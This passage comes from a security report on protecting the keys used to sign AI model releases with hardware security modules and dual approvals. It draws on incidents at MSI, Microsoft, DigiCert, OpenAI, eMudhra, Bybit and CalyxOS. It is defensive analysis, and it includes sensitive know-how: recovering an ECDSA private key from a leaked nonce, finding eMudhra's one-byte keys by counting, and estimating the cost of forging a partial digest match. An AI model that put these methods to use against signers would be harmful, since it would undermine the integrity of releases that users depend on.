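| **DigiCert, 2026** | In hardware tokens, as the rules required | Certificates in its customers' names | No |
| **OpenAI, 2026** | Within reach of an automated signing job | Probably nothing | It would have prevented theft but not misuse |

### Keys that attackers could copy

The breach of MSI, a maker of PCs and motherboards, is the clearest case for an HSM. Attackers broke into the company in March 2023, and its source code later appeared online with private keys inside. Keys that never left an HSM could not have leaked this way. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware-security company Binarly, counted firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys that affected 166 products. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions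 for Years* puts the second figure at 116.

Boot Guard makes the clean-up very hard. It checks a PC's firmware against a chain of keys, and the manufacturer burns the digest of the top public key into the PC's chipset. Nobody can change that digest afterwards, so a new key protects only new PCs. Binarly expects revoking such keys to take years where it is possible at all. *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Binarly's chief executive as saying that MSI also lacked the automated patching that Dell and HP have. Binarly found no malicious changes in the firmware on MSI's website, but this can't rule out forgeries distributed elsewhere.

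Binarly also found a previously leaked Boot Guard key in devices from both Intel and Supermicro, and suspected that Intel had been generating keys for other manufacturers. If a supplier creates a publisher's key and keeps a copy, the publisher's HSM protects only the publisher's copy.

The stolen Microsoft key signed login tokens, which services use to identify who has logged in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, used the key to forge tokens and read email. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's token-checking software made it accept the forged tokens for business and government accounts too. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, as well as 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

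Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it was still valid in May 2023. Staff replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped the practice after a major outage linked to it. Microsoft had no system to warn staff when a key was getting old.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and first said that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, but later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. In March 2024, its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave the secure signing environment, and that Storm-0558 then reached it through an engineer's account. If so, an HSM would probably have prevented the theft, because the key would never have been in the signing computer's memory.

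The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated key storage, with dedicated HSMs where feasible, but accepts that ordinary HSMs may not be practical at some scales. Microsoft, with more than a billion customers, can cite that limit, but it doesn't apply to a model publisher that signs 12 releases a year.

Microsoft revoked the key in late June 2023, and Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the mailboxes. Revocation worked this quickly because Microsoft's own servers check the tokens. Model publishers lack this advantage because users check signatures on machines the publishers can't reach. Microsoft also had to fix the flaw in its checking software, clear stored data in other systems and replace its other signing keys. The investigation was still open nine months later, and the Board considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

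The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert its own staff had written. Microsoft's systems had accepted tokens that Microsoft never issued. Google guards against this by recording many of its login credentials in a database when it issues them, so it can recognize forgeries. The closest equivalent for models is to have users reject any signature that is missing from a public log, so a thief would have to record each forgery there.

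The Board also recommends keeping access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. For a root key with a ten-year life, that means at least 12 years of logs.

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that protect their owners' cryptocurrency. Each wallet contains a key, shared with many other wallets, that proves to Keystone's website that it is genuine. In October 2026, Keystone announced that an attacker had obtained this key through a flaw in a monitoring tool on the website (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026). Counterfeit wallets can now pass the check, although Keystone hasn't reported finding any.

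Keystone hasn't disclosed where it stored the key. An HSM could have protected the company's copy but not the copies in customers' wallets, which a thief could buy and try to open. Model signing avoids this weakness, because users need only the public key to check a signature.

Nobody can rewrite the key in a finished wallet, so Keystone will destroy 18,835 unsold devices. It considers a wallet it has already sold genuine if the wallet passes the check and arrived before 20 October, the day the company discovered the intrusion. Owners who received a wallet with the old key after that date have to ask Keystone's support staff to confirm that it is genuine. But Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in, so the cut-off may be too late. A model publisher whose issuing key was stolen would face the same problem when deciding which timestamped signatures to keep trusting.

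### Signatures obtained without stealing a key

When an intruder broke into Red Hat's systems in August 2008, the company was protecting two release keys in different ways. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 used a key from 1999, stored on a hard disk and protected by a passphrase. Cox (2007) explained in *New Red Hat Signing Keys* that any employee who could sign with this key could also take a copy of it. For version 5, Red Hat created a new key in nShield HSMs, so it could withdraw an employee's permission to sign and know that they hadn't kept a copy.

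According to Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), the intruder got altered packages signed for both versions. The packages contained OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. The notice doesn't mention HSMs or explain how the intruder got the signatures, but together with Cox's article it strongly suggests that the HSMs signed the altered files for version 5. If so, the key in the HSMs was as open to misuse as the key on the disk.

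Red Hat's clean-up was fairly small. It released new packages and a script to detect the bad ones, and was confident that its own update service had never distributed them. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* adds that nobody knew of any copies circulating elsewhere as of 27 August.

Red Hat also kept both keys. Its *Product Signing Keys* lists each one as the key for updates to the products that already used it. The HSMs may have made it easier to keep the newer key, but the older key was on the disk, so Red Hat presumably had other reasons to believe that nobody had copied it.

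The Fedora Project, which makes a free Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, made a different choice and replaced its signing keys after an intrusion the same month. According to its *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion*, the signing key had been temporarily on the affected computer. The intruder began preparing an altered OpenSSH package there less than seven hours after the last official signing session. Fedora's leaders didn't think the intruder had the passphrase, but they made the change anyway because users downloaded packages from many outside mirrors (SC Magazine's *Red Hat warns of Fedora, OpenSSH compromises*). Open-weight models spread the same way, so their publishers would have the same reason for caution.

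Because it used HSMs, Red Hat also had to plan for losing a key. It created an emergency key on a standalone computer, printed the private key and its passphrase, stored the printouts separately and destroyed the digital copies. Cox (2010) explains in *Why Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 has a new package signing key* that staff could type the key back in if the HSMs failed. The operating system already includes the matching public key, so users wouldn't have to decide whether to trust a new one. A model publisher could do the same, but a thief who found both printouts would have a key that users already trusted.

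The attack on DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority, began with a support chat on 2 April 2026. The attacker sent a ZIP file disguised as a screenshot, and malware infected two support employees' computers. DigiCert found one infection the next day but missed the other until 14 April, according to SecurityWeek. Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* identifies the company's incident report as bug 2033170 in Mozilla's tracker for certificate authorities.

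From there, the attackers reached a feature that shows support staff a customer's view of DigiCert's portal, including the initialization codes that customers use to collect their certificates. With a code, a hardware token and the right software, the attackers could obtain both a certificate and its private key, as heise online's *After malware attack* explains.

DigiCert's *Reissue your Code Signing certificate* requires customers to use a certified hardware device for these certificates. The rule didn't help here, because the attackers could put the keys on their own hardware tokens.

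The attackers obtained 27 certificates and used them to get malware past SmartScreen, the Windows filter for suspicious programs. DigiCert revoked these and 33 others within 24 hours of finding them. Lenovo and Tencent were among the affected customers, though the attack did not depend on either company losing a key. DigiCert (2026) reported no evidence of wider harm. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reports that the group behind the attack has used at least 75 signing certificates since 2024. Revoking one batch is therefore unlikely to stop it.

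A model publisher that certifies its own issuing keys has no such portal, but it could still certify an attacker's key if nobody checked the request's digest at the key ceremony.

The claim that an HSM removes the single point of theft is therefore largely right, but there may still be a single point of misuse, because attackers who can't copy the key can look for a person or program allowed to request signatures. Misuse was easier to clean up in these cases because Red Hat could list the altered packages and DigiCert could revoke 60 certificates.

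### The malware in OpenAI's signing job

The incident at OpenAI involved Mac apps, not model weights, but a publisher that signs models from an automated pipeline could be attacked in the same way. It unfolded as follows:

1. Attackers took over the account of the developer who maintains Axios, a library that many programs use to send web requests. On 31 March 2026, they published two poisoned versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).
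2. An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded one of these versions and ran it.
3. The job had access to OpenAI's signing certificate. It also had the credentials for notarization, in which Apple scans an app for malware before the developer distributes it.
4. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate.
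5. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. It announced the incident on 10 April and set 8 May as the date for revoking the old certificate.

A certificate by itself is public, so the concern was its private key. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) doesn't describe how the company stored this key. But it says theft was unlikely partly because of when the job received the certificate, which suggests that the key arrived in a form that software could copy.

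The certificate was probably not stolen, but OpenAI still had to do substantial work to replace it. It hired outside investigators, rebuilt its apps, checked every notarization made with the old credentials and worked with Apple to block new ones. Everyone who used ChatGPT, Codex or the Atlas browser as a Mac app had to update. From 8 May, older versions lost support and might stop working, because macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with the old certificate.

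OpenAI delayed the revocation so that users had time to update. It could wait because macOS also checks for notarization, which is Apple's approval of an app. A thief with the key could have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would have blocked it by default without that approval. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse.

If the key had been non-exportable and held in an HSM or cloud key service, the malware could have requested signatures while the job was running, but it couldn't have copied the key. OpenAI could then have compared the signing log with its list of builds. If every signature matched an expected file, OpenAI would have had little reason to replace the certificate, and users might not have had to do anything. The malware might have stolen the login that the job used to request signatures, but OpenAI could have replaced that login without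 affecting users.

The HSM would not have kept the malware out or stopped it from requesting a signature on its own file. It also would not have detected a change the malware made to an app just before the job signed it. In that case, the log would have contained the expected number of signatures, and OpenAI would still have had to check its published apps for changes, as it did. Keyless signing has the same weakness.

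OpenAI blames two settings for letting the malware in. The job referred to an outside component by a floating tag, which the maintainer can move to a different version, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. The job also set no minimum age for new packages. A delay of a few days would have given others time to notice the malicious version.

A model publisher can reduce this risk further by separating the build from the signing. The HSM needs only the 32-byte digest of the manifest, so the signing job can be a small program that downloads no outside packages. The build job can use whatever libraries it needs but should have no permission to sign. Malware in the build job could still alter the weights, so someone has to check the digest independently.

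A similar scare would be harder for a model publisher to handle. OpenAI could rely on Apple to block fake apps and on built-in updates to deliver the real ones. Nobody notarizes model weights, and a downloaded model doesn't update itself. An offline root would make the issuing key easier to replace, but the publisher would still have to get the revocation notice to users.

### Extracting keys from certified hardware

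Researchers have occasionally broken the protection of the hardware itself. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab presented EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers private keys from YubiKeys by measuring the faint electromagnetic signals they give off while signing. It affects ECDSA, the usual signature scheme for models. One half of an ECDSA signature is

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

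where h comes from the digest, r is the other half of the signature, d is the private key, and n is a fixed number that belongs to the curve. The device picks a new secret number k for every signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

The YubiKey's Infineon chip took slightly different amounts of time to divide by k depending on the value of k. Roche could detect these differences in the signals and use them to work out k.

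The attacker needs to open the token's case and take measurements for a few minutes with equipment that costs roughly €10,000. They also need the PIN if the token asks for it before signing. Yubico fixed the flaw in newer YubiKeys by replacing Infineon's code, but owners can't update the old ones and have to buy replacements. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, during which products with Infineon's code passed about 80 high-level security evaluations. A certified device may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that the evaluators missed. The numbered bags that PTI uses at its DNS ceremonies would help, because an attacker who borrowed a token would have to open its bag first.

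In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of the wallet maker Ledger presented an attack that is more worrying because it needed no measuring equipment. They found bugs in the way a commercial HSM, from a manufacturer they didn't name, handled PKCS#11 commands. Malformed commands let them take control of the HSM without logging in and read all its keys. A second flaw, in the way the HSM checked its updates, let them install altered firmware that would stay on it. The manufacturer fixed the bugs in a firmware update.

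An intruder on the signing computer could have used such an attack to steal the key, which is what an HSM is supposed to prevent. An offline HSM is much less exposed because the attacker first has to get malicious software onto the ceremony laptop.

In 2025, Google researchers reported flaws in Entrust's nShield network HSMs, most of which required physical access to exploit. An attacker could open the outer case without leaving visible signs, connect to internal debugging ports, change the software that runs the appliance and erase records of tampering. The flaws make it harder for owners to tell whether anyone has opened the device, but they affect the appliance around the HSM and have not been shown to let an attacker read out a key. Owners need to install Entrust's updates and control who can enter the room where the device is kept.

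A publisher that locks its root HSM in a safe for a year has to plan for such updates. Before each ceremony, it should check the manufacturer's security notices and test any new firmware on a spare device. An update may also leave the HSM temporarily without FIPS certification, since each certificate covers particular firmware versions. A publisher with no legal duty to use certified hardware should usually put fixing a known flaw ahead of staying certified.

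Attackers can extract keys from an HSM, but the token and appliance attacks mostly need physical access, and the manufacturers fixed the software flaws once they knew of them. In the five incidents where attackers succeeded, they found keys outside an HSM or bypassed it, and none of them is known to have broken into one.

### Why these incidents can't give a theft rate

Six incidents are enough to show how keys leak and how attackers misuse signing systems, but not how often either happens. Intruders who look for a key held in an HSM may leave after finding nothing to copy. The organization would then have no theft to report and might never learn that the HSM had helped, so the published cases probably understate what HSMs prevent.

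The cases also became public for different reasons. The MSI keys turned up in leaked files. DigiCert filed its report in a public tracker for certificate authorities. OpenAI disclosed a theft that it thought had probably failed, but another company might have replaced the certificate without explaining why. Microsoft learned of its stolen key only because a customer had paid for extra logging and used it well. Other thefts may still be undiscovered, especially where the thief signs only a few files for chosen victims.

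To compare theft rates, researchers would need to know how many organizations keep signing keys in files, how many use HSMs, and how often intruders reach each kind of system. Even a lower theft rate among HSM users wouldn't prove that the hardware was responsible, because organizations that buy HSMs may also be more careful in other ways. The way each attack worked is stronger evidence. MSI's keys could not have leaked with its source code if they had existed only inside HSMs, however common such leaks are.

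## Whether ceremonies and approvals catch mistakes and insiders

An HSM stores whatever key the staff load into it and signs whatever digest an authorized user sends. Publishers rely on key ceremonies to catch mistakes in creating the key, and on approvals to stop a careless or dishonest employee from misusing it.

A key ceremony can fail to catch weak keys. In April 2025, eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, created keys at a scripted ceremony with HSMs that worked correctly. Eight of the keys it later certified were so weak that anyone could calculate the private keys from the public certificates.

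### One line of code at eMudhra

eMudhra's incident report, filed on Mozilla's bug tracker as bug 2083449, traces the weak keys to a single line in a Python script. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) describes the report in detail. On 30 April 2025, eMudhra generated keys for 16 intermediate certificate authorities, the equivalent of a model publisher's issuing keys. Eight were ECDSA keys, and eight used RSA, an older signature scheme.

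The company made the keys on HSMs from one manufacturer, Utimaco, but meant to use them on Crypto4A HSMs in the US and Europe. HSMs from different manufacturers have few ways to exchange keys, so eMudhra's staff wrote a script for the transfer. The ceremony then went as follows:

1. The Utimaco HSM generated a strong key pair for each authority.
2. To rehearse the transfer, the script had the HSM encrypt each private key under a wrap key and decrypt it again. Under an approved exception, staff had switched off the HSM's FIPS-approved mode.
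3. The script read each private key into the ceremony computer's memory and rebuilt the key from that copy. For the ECDSA keys, one line kept only the first of the 48 bytes.
4. Each of these authorities now had a strong key and a weak one. Their labels were the same or nearly the same (eMudhra's accounts differ).
5. Staff sent the weak key for certification by mistake, and eMudhra's root key signed it.

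Sectigo, another certificate authority, then certified the same weak keys in May 2025. It worked from the requests eMudhra had sent, so it added a second signature but no independent check of the keys.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, finds it ironic that a test introduced the flaw and that the transfer was meant to satisfy customers' security rules about where their data is kept. The test would have done no harm with throwaway keys, but eMudhra rehearsed with the keys it was about to certify, so what was left over from the rehearsal could be used.

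### Finding a one-byte key

An ECDSA private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point

Q = d·G

where G is a fixed point on the curve that everyone uses. On the P-384 curve, which eMudhra used, *d* should be a random number of 384 bits. That allows about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possibilities, far too many to try.

A byte has 256 possible values, and zero does not give a valid public key, so 255 remain. To find *d*, an attacker takes Q from the certificate and compares it with G, 2·G, 3·G and so on, adding G each time, until one matches. This takes at most 254 additions.

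Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight private keys in less than a second on a laptop. The keys were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. They all use the same base point G, so a list of the first 237 multiples of G contains all eight public keys.

None of the usual checks could have found the problem. The point 4·G is as valid as any other point on the curve, and a key of 4 produces signatures that verify normally, so a test signature at the end of the ceremony would have succeeded. The certificates also passed automated format checks and two annual cycles of WebTrust, the standard audit for certificate authorities.

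Auditors mainly examine the procedure. emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, published a 2024 auditor's report on an earlier root key ceremony. The auditor describes reviewing the plan, comparing the key-generation script with industry practice and testing the controls during the ceremony. Witnesses similarly confirm that the group followed each step. At eMudhra, the group could follow the steps exactly and still get a weak key, because the error was in the software that carried them out.

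### The missing comparison

eMudhra could have caught the error by comparing the public key in each certificate request with the one the HSM returned when it first generated the key. Changing the private key from a 384-bit number to 4 also changes the public key completely. If a witness had written down the original public key's digest before the transfer test, it would not have matched the request. The witness has to write it down at that point, because a digest taken after the test would have come from the weak key and matched perfectly.

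This check would also catch an insider. Nothing suggests that eMudhra's programmer acted deliberately, but a dishonest one could have replaced each key with a long number that only they knew. Outsiders could not have found such a key by counting up from 1, but its public half would still have differed from the original. Testing for small private keys would catch only the accidental error, though it takes almost no computation and will practically never reject a good key, because the chance that a properly random P-384 key is below 256 is less than 1 in 10¹¹³.

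The comparison wouldn't have revealed what happened to the eight RSA keys. On 19 October 2026, eMudhra said these were unaffected because the script had handled them differently. By early November it had found that the script had read them into the computer's memory too, but without shortening them. Their public keys therefore matched, even though the private keys had been outside the HSM. The company could not reliably determine from its logs and files how the computer had handled the keys, so it revoked those eight authorities as well. The eight authorities had issued 195 certificates, 29 of them for eMudhra's own domains.

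If staff had marked the keys as sensitive, the script should have stopped with an error at step 3. Switching off FIPS-approved mode may have removed that protection, and the people who approved the exception probably saw only a description of a transfer test. If anyone asks to relax an HSM's settings during a ceremony, a model publisher should stop and repeat the test with a spare key.

### The warning in June 2025

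eMudhra had a chance to find the weak keys within six weeks. On 29 May 2025, it published revocation lists, which are signed lists of withdrawn certificates, for six of the eight new authorities. Their signatures didn't verify. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the tracker's record of that incident, shows that Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June, but a mail filter quarantined the message. Sectigo wrote again on 5 June. Just over 11 hours later, eMudhra had published corrected lists.

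eMudhra concluded that an employee had signed the lists with the wrong key. The keys used didn't match the certificates, but they were presumably the strong ones from the start of the ceremony, and eMudhra fixed the lists by re-signing them with the weak keys. It asked why staff had picked the wrong key but never established why each authority had two keys.

eMudhra then automated the process and added a check that every new list's signature matches the certificate. A weak key passes that check as long as the certificate contains it. The new system therefore made it less likely that anyone would use a strong key by accident again, which had been the only visible symptom of the problem. Mozilla's tracker lists the incident as fixed.

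Another 16 months passed before a researcher known only as Wayne reported the keys on 17 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026), Chrome blocked the six website authorities 100 minutes after receiving the report, and Firefox blocked them that night. Helme warns that many other programs, including git and Python, don't check for revoked certificates by default. People also use git and Python to download models.

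eMudhra revoked the eight authorities on 18 October. Four days later, eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global market for website certificates. The company said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). That is weak reassurance, because anyone who calculated a key could have used it without touching eMudhra's systems.

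### Approving a signature without seeing what it covers

Approvals of individual signatures can fail in a similar way, with several people relying on the same faulty information. The approvers may see little more than the digest that goes to the HSM. Suppose a release system asks two managers to approve "version 4.1" and displays a 64-character digest beneath the name. The managers can see that a release is due, but they can't tell from the digest which files it belongs to. An intruder who controls the release system can show them the right name with the digest of a poisoned model.

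The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows how a whole quorum can approve the wrong transaction. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that needed signatures from several people, each using their own hardware device. The signers viewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, which supplied the wallet software. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers had altered the page's code to act maliciously only for selected wallets, including Bybit's.

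The web page showed the signers a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent their devices a different instruction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The devices couldn't display that instruction in a readily understandable form, so the signers relied on the web page and signed. The attackers took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The attackers did not need to steal any signer's key. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. A single signer could have stopped the theft by calculating the transaction's hash on an unrelated computer and comparing it with the one shown on the device.

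Model publishers are in a better position to make this comparison, because they already have the files and sign rarely.

### An approval with two independent digests

An approval for the 1 TB release can build on the offline routine, in which two people hash the files separately. Here they also sign statements about the digest, so the HSM can stay connected to the release system:

1. When the training team chooses the final weights, it saves the 80 release files in storage that nobody can overwrite. It also gives the safety testers a copy, which they use for their tests.
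2. Before the release, one approver hashes the training team's saved copy and another hashes the testers' copy. They use separate computers with different administrators, and preferably different hashing programs.
3. Each approver writes down the digest of their manifest before seeing anyone else's.
4. The signing computer shows the digest it is about to send. Both approvers compare all 64 characters with their own.
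5. Each approver uses a personal security key to sign a short statement containing the model's name, its version and the digest. A small signing program contacts the HSM only if both statements contain the digest it has been asked to sign.
6. The HSM signs once and locks. Both approvers verify the signature against their own manifests, and a third person checks that the HSM's log shows exactly one new signature.

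The two programs have to list the files in the same order and format, or the digests will differ for harmless reasons. Even a hidden file that one operating system adds to the folder will cause a mismatch. When the digests differ, the approvers should compare the manifests line by line to find out why. If they get used to approving releases despite mismatches, the check becomes useless.

Comparing only part of the digest isn't safe. If approvers check only the first four and last four characters, they compare 32 bits, and an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to make a poisoned model's digest match. For each attempt, the attacker can change a few words in a small text file and rehash only that file and the 10-kilobyte manifest, not the whole terabyte. At about 10 microseconds per attempt, the search takes around 12 hours on one processor core, or less than an hour on 16.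 Matching all 64 characters is infeasible.

Step 6 deals with a falsified screen like the one at Bybit. If malware sends the HSM a different digest from the one on the screen, the resulting signature will not verify against the approvers' manifests. The malware could instead request signatures on both digests and return only the signature on the correct digest, but the log would contain two entries. If the log is complete and shows one signature, and that signature verifies for the correct manifest, the HSM cannot also have signed the poisoned model.

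| What goes wrong | What the approvers find |
|---|---|
| **An intruder swaps a file on the release server** | The server's digest differs from both of theirs. |
| **Malware controls one approver's computer** | The other approver's digest doesn't match. |
| **The signing screen shows a false digest** | The signature fails to verify, or the log shows an extra one. |
| **Staff pick the wrong version of the weights** | The digests differ, unless the testers received the same wrong version. |
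| **Someone alters the weights before the copies are made** | Everything matches. |
| **Both approvers are dishonest** | They can approve a poisoned model together. |

### What matching digests can't detect

If an employee adds poisoned training data, or edits the weights before the training team saves them, both copies will contain the change and their digests will match. Safety tests may reveal the change, but they probably wouldn't trigger a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase.

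A publisher can narrow this gap by recording digests earlier, for example whenever the training system saves its progress. Comparing digests would then reveal a later edit to a saved file. The training data and training software would still need their own checks.

The publisher may also have to convert the weights to another format after testing, which changes the digests. Each approver can separately convert their own copy and compare the results. Liu and Tsai's small trial with quantized models suggests that this can work, but only if the publisher records the software version and every setting.

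The comparison is still valuable because it establishes that the publisher signs the same files its safety team tested, or files produced from them by a conversion that two people repeated.

### Finding bad signatures afterwards

Approvals can fail, so a publisher also needs a way to discover bad signatures. An HSM's audit log helps only if staff configure it before creating the key. *Publicly auditable YubiHSM*, developer notes by karalabe on a small HSM from Yubico, reports that by default the device logs when it starts up but not the commands it carries out. The log holds 62 entries, after which new ones overwrite the old.

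The owner can turn on logging for each type of command and set the HSM to stop accepting commands when the log is full, until someone saves it. The owner can also lock these settings until a factory reset, which erases the keys. If the owner locks them before creating the release key, the device can't sign with that key without adding a log entry. karalabe also logs the commands for exporting keys, so that no one can export a backup unnoticed.

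The log records which key made a signature and the size of the input, but not the digest. Approvers can therefore use it to detect an extra signature, but they have to check the signature against their own manifests to detect a substituted one.

An HSM log is less useful as evidence for outsiders, because the owner can stop publishing new entries while still using the HSM, and outsiders can't tell whether the device is idle. karalabe considered requiring the owner to log an unpredictable value, the latest Bitcoin block's hash, at regular deadlines. The owner would do this by asking the HSM to delete nonexistent keys whose numbers spelled out the hash. karalabe withdrew the idea because the HSM doesn't sign its log entries, so they prove nothing by themselves.

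A public signing log is stronger in this respect. Chrome accepts website certificates only with evidence that they are in public logs, and in the eMudhra case, no certificates from the six weak website authorities had appeared there. Google could therefore say that Chrome would not have trusted a forged one by default. The logs did not support the same conclusion about programs that don't check them, or about the two weak authorities for software signing. A public log of model signatures would likewise protect only users whose software rejects unlogged signatures.

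Catching a mistake also requires someone to test for the right flaw. Hanno, the developer of badkeys, a free tool for finding insecure keys, regularly scanned a public database that contained the eMudhra certificates. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) recalls that a user suggested a test for small elliptic-curve keys in November 2025. Hanno wrote a script that generated keys up to 16, including eMudhra's key of 4, but then looked for a more elegant method and turned to other work. Adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the flaw about 11 months earlier.

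## What the arrangement costs in staff, money and delay

Checking digests, rehearsing ceremonies and reading logs all take staff time, and few organizations publish how much. CalyxOS, a privacy-focused version of Android from the non-profit Calyx Institute, is unusually open about it. Its team reported progress for almost a year while rebuilding the signing process, and users went without security updates for most of that time.

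### The departures that stopped CalyxOS's releases

The founder of the institute behind CalyxOS and the project's technical lead both left in 2025. On 1 August, CalyxOS (2025) told its users that it would replace its signing keys, which it considers good practice when senior people with access to the keys leave. It had no reason to think anyone had stolen them, but copies may have remained in backups that other people could reach, and the team wanted new keys with no unknown copies.

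This was hard on users. According to a thread on the forum of GrapheneOS, a rival project, a CalyxOS phone checks the operating system's signature when it starts, and an update can't replace the key it uses for this check (*departure of calyx calyxos leadership and discontinuation of calyxos updates*). CalyxOS phones were also stuck with the patches of June 2025, according to the thread, and lacked fixes for two flaws that attackers could exploit remotely through the cellular radio. The CalyxOS team advised people to uninstall the system, and anyone who wanted to return later would have to install it from scratch.

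The team expected the work to take four to six months. It took longer:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| **Late June 2025** | Regular updates stop. |
| **1 August 2025** | The team announces new keys and gives its estimate. |
| **November 2025** | It chooses an HSM. |
| **January 2026** | Outside reviewers examine the scripts for the key ceremony. |
| **24 February 2026** | The team reports that the ceremony is complete. |
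| **4 May 2026** | It announces a test build. |
| **1 July 2026** | Full releases resume. |

The new signing process was therefore ready nearly seven months after the announcement, only slightly later than planned. The other four months had several causes. CalyxOS (2026) reported that the keys still needed testing and that a short-staffed IT team took weeks to repair the code review server after it failed. The team was also moving to a new version of Android just as Google began publishing its source code less often.

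CalyxOS might have avoided part of the gap by signing patches with the old keys until the new ones were ready. It could evidently still sign updates for existing phones, because in August 2025 it sent them one last update warning users about the pause (CalyxOS, 2025). Without its technical lead, it may have lacked the staff to keep issuing patches while replacing the keys. A model publisher in the same position should normally keep using the old key until the new one works, unless it has evidence that the old key was stolen.

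### Fifty keys on a $650 device

The CalyxOS team considered Amazon's dedicated cloud HSMs, network appliances from Thales and Entrust, and several small USB devices. It chose the YubiHSM 2, a USB device from Yubico, as an interim solution. The talk *open source hsm based aosp signing* gives its price as about $650, while other HSMs cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. An HSM from Nitrokey was cheaper, but the team couldn't get one and saw no audit log among its features.

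The low-priced YubiHSM 2 can't hold all the keys CalyxOS needs. CalyxOS supports more than 20 phone models, each with its own key, and needs about 50 keys in all. The team stores them outside the device, encrypted under a wrap key, and loads them when needed. A model publisher with one root key and one or two issuing keys wouldn't have this problem.

To back up the wrap key, the team divided it among five people using Shamir's method, with three needed to restore it. The YubiHSM 2 can't divide a key by itself, so a computer has to hold the complete wrap key for a moment. For this step, the team bought a laptop from a randomly chosen shop just before the ceremony, so that nobody could have tampered with it in advance. They kept it offline and started it from Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace on the computer. Most of the team attended in person, and others could take part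 remotely.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the ceremony's scripts in one week of work and reported three findings (*Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts*, 2026). The most serious was that the scripts' checks after a factory reset couldn't rule out a rogue administrator key, which would have given someone else a way into the new HSM. The team might not have found this in a rehearsal, because a device with an extra administrator can still work normally.

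Connecting Android's signing tools to the HSM was probably more work than the ceremony. The CalyxOS team says all these tools support PKCS#11, but found no ready-made way to sign a complete Android build with it. One tool never closed its connections, so the HSM eventually refused new ones. Another was too buggy to use. The team lists nine changes it had to make to Android's code.

Model publishers can skip most of this, because the OpenSSF tool already works with PKCS#11 devices and each release needs only one signature. They can also learn from CalyxOS, which had to start over and now has an arrangement under which nobody who leaves should be able to take a usable key. The team can withdraw that person's access and carry on. For a small organization, avoiding a year like the one CalyxOS spent starting over may be the best financial argument for an HSM.

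### Tools that fail during a ceremony

The University of Cologne team of CCAT, an observatory project, created the project's root key on 29 April 2026. The ceremony needed only two people and two small Nitrokey HSMs. CCAT's *Lessons learned* lists 12 problems and corrections, most of them about software.

The most dangerous problem led CCAT to allow only one connected HSM at a time. The team had planned to leave both plugged in and tell them apart by their labels, but a new device has no label until someone initializes it. The initialization command uses whichever HSM the computer detected first, so the operator could have set up the wrong one as the root. The same mistake at a later ceremony would be worse, because initializing an HSM wipes it and CCAT has no backup of its root key.

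The original order of steps required seven swaps between HSMs, each a chance to pick up the wrong device. The team cut this to two by grouping the steps for each HSM. At each swap, the operator now reads out the device's serial number for the witness to check.

Much of the remaining trouble came from the command-line software. The commands for creating and signing certificates took their inputs in different orders, and an option described in older documentation didn't exist in the installed version. PINs also needed care because some symbols are in different places on American and German keyboards. Three wrong attempts at the user PIN block the user's access, and 15 at the security officer's PIN make the device permanently unusable.

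In *Certificate authority ceremonies*, CCAT doesn't say how many hours the ceremony took. It put the issuing key into service five days later, and its notes on that work include a heading about bugs that "ate real hours". The playbook had allowed about five minutes of downtime for the switch itself.

The corrected script should make the next ceremony easier, but CCAT expects to replace its root only about every ten years, and by then the commands will probably have changed again. A publisher that uses its root once a year has to keep its script working, and some of its staff will remember how the last ceremony went.

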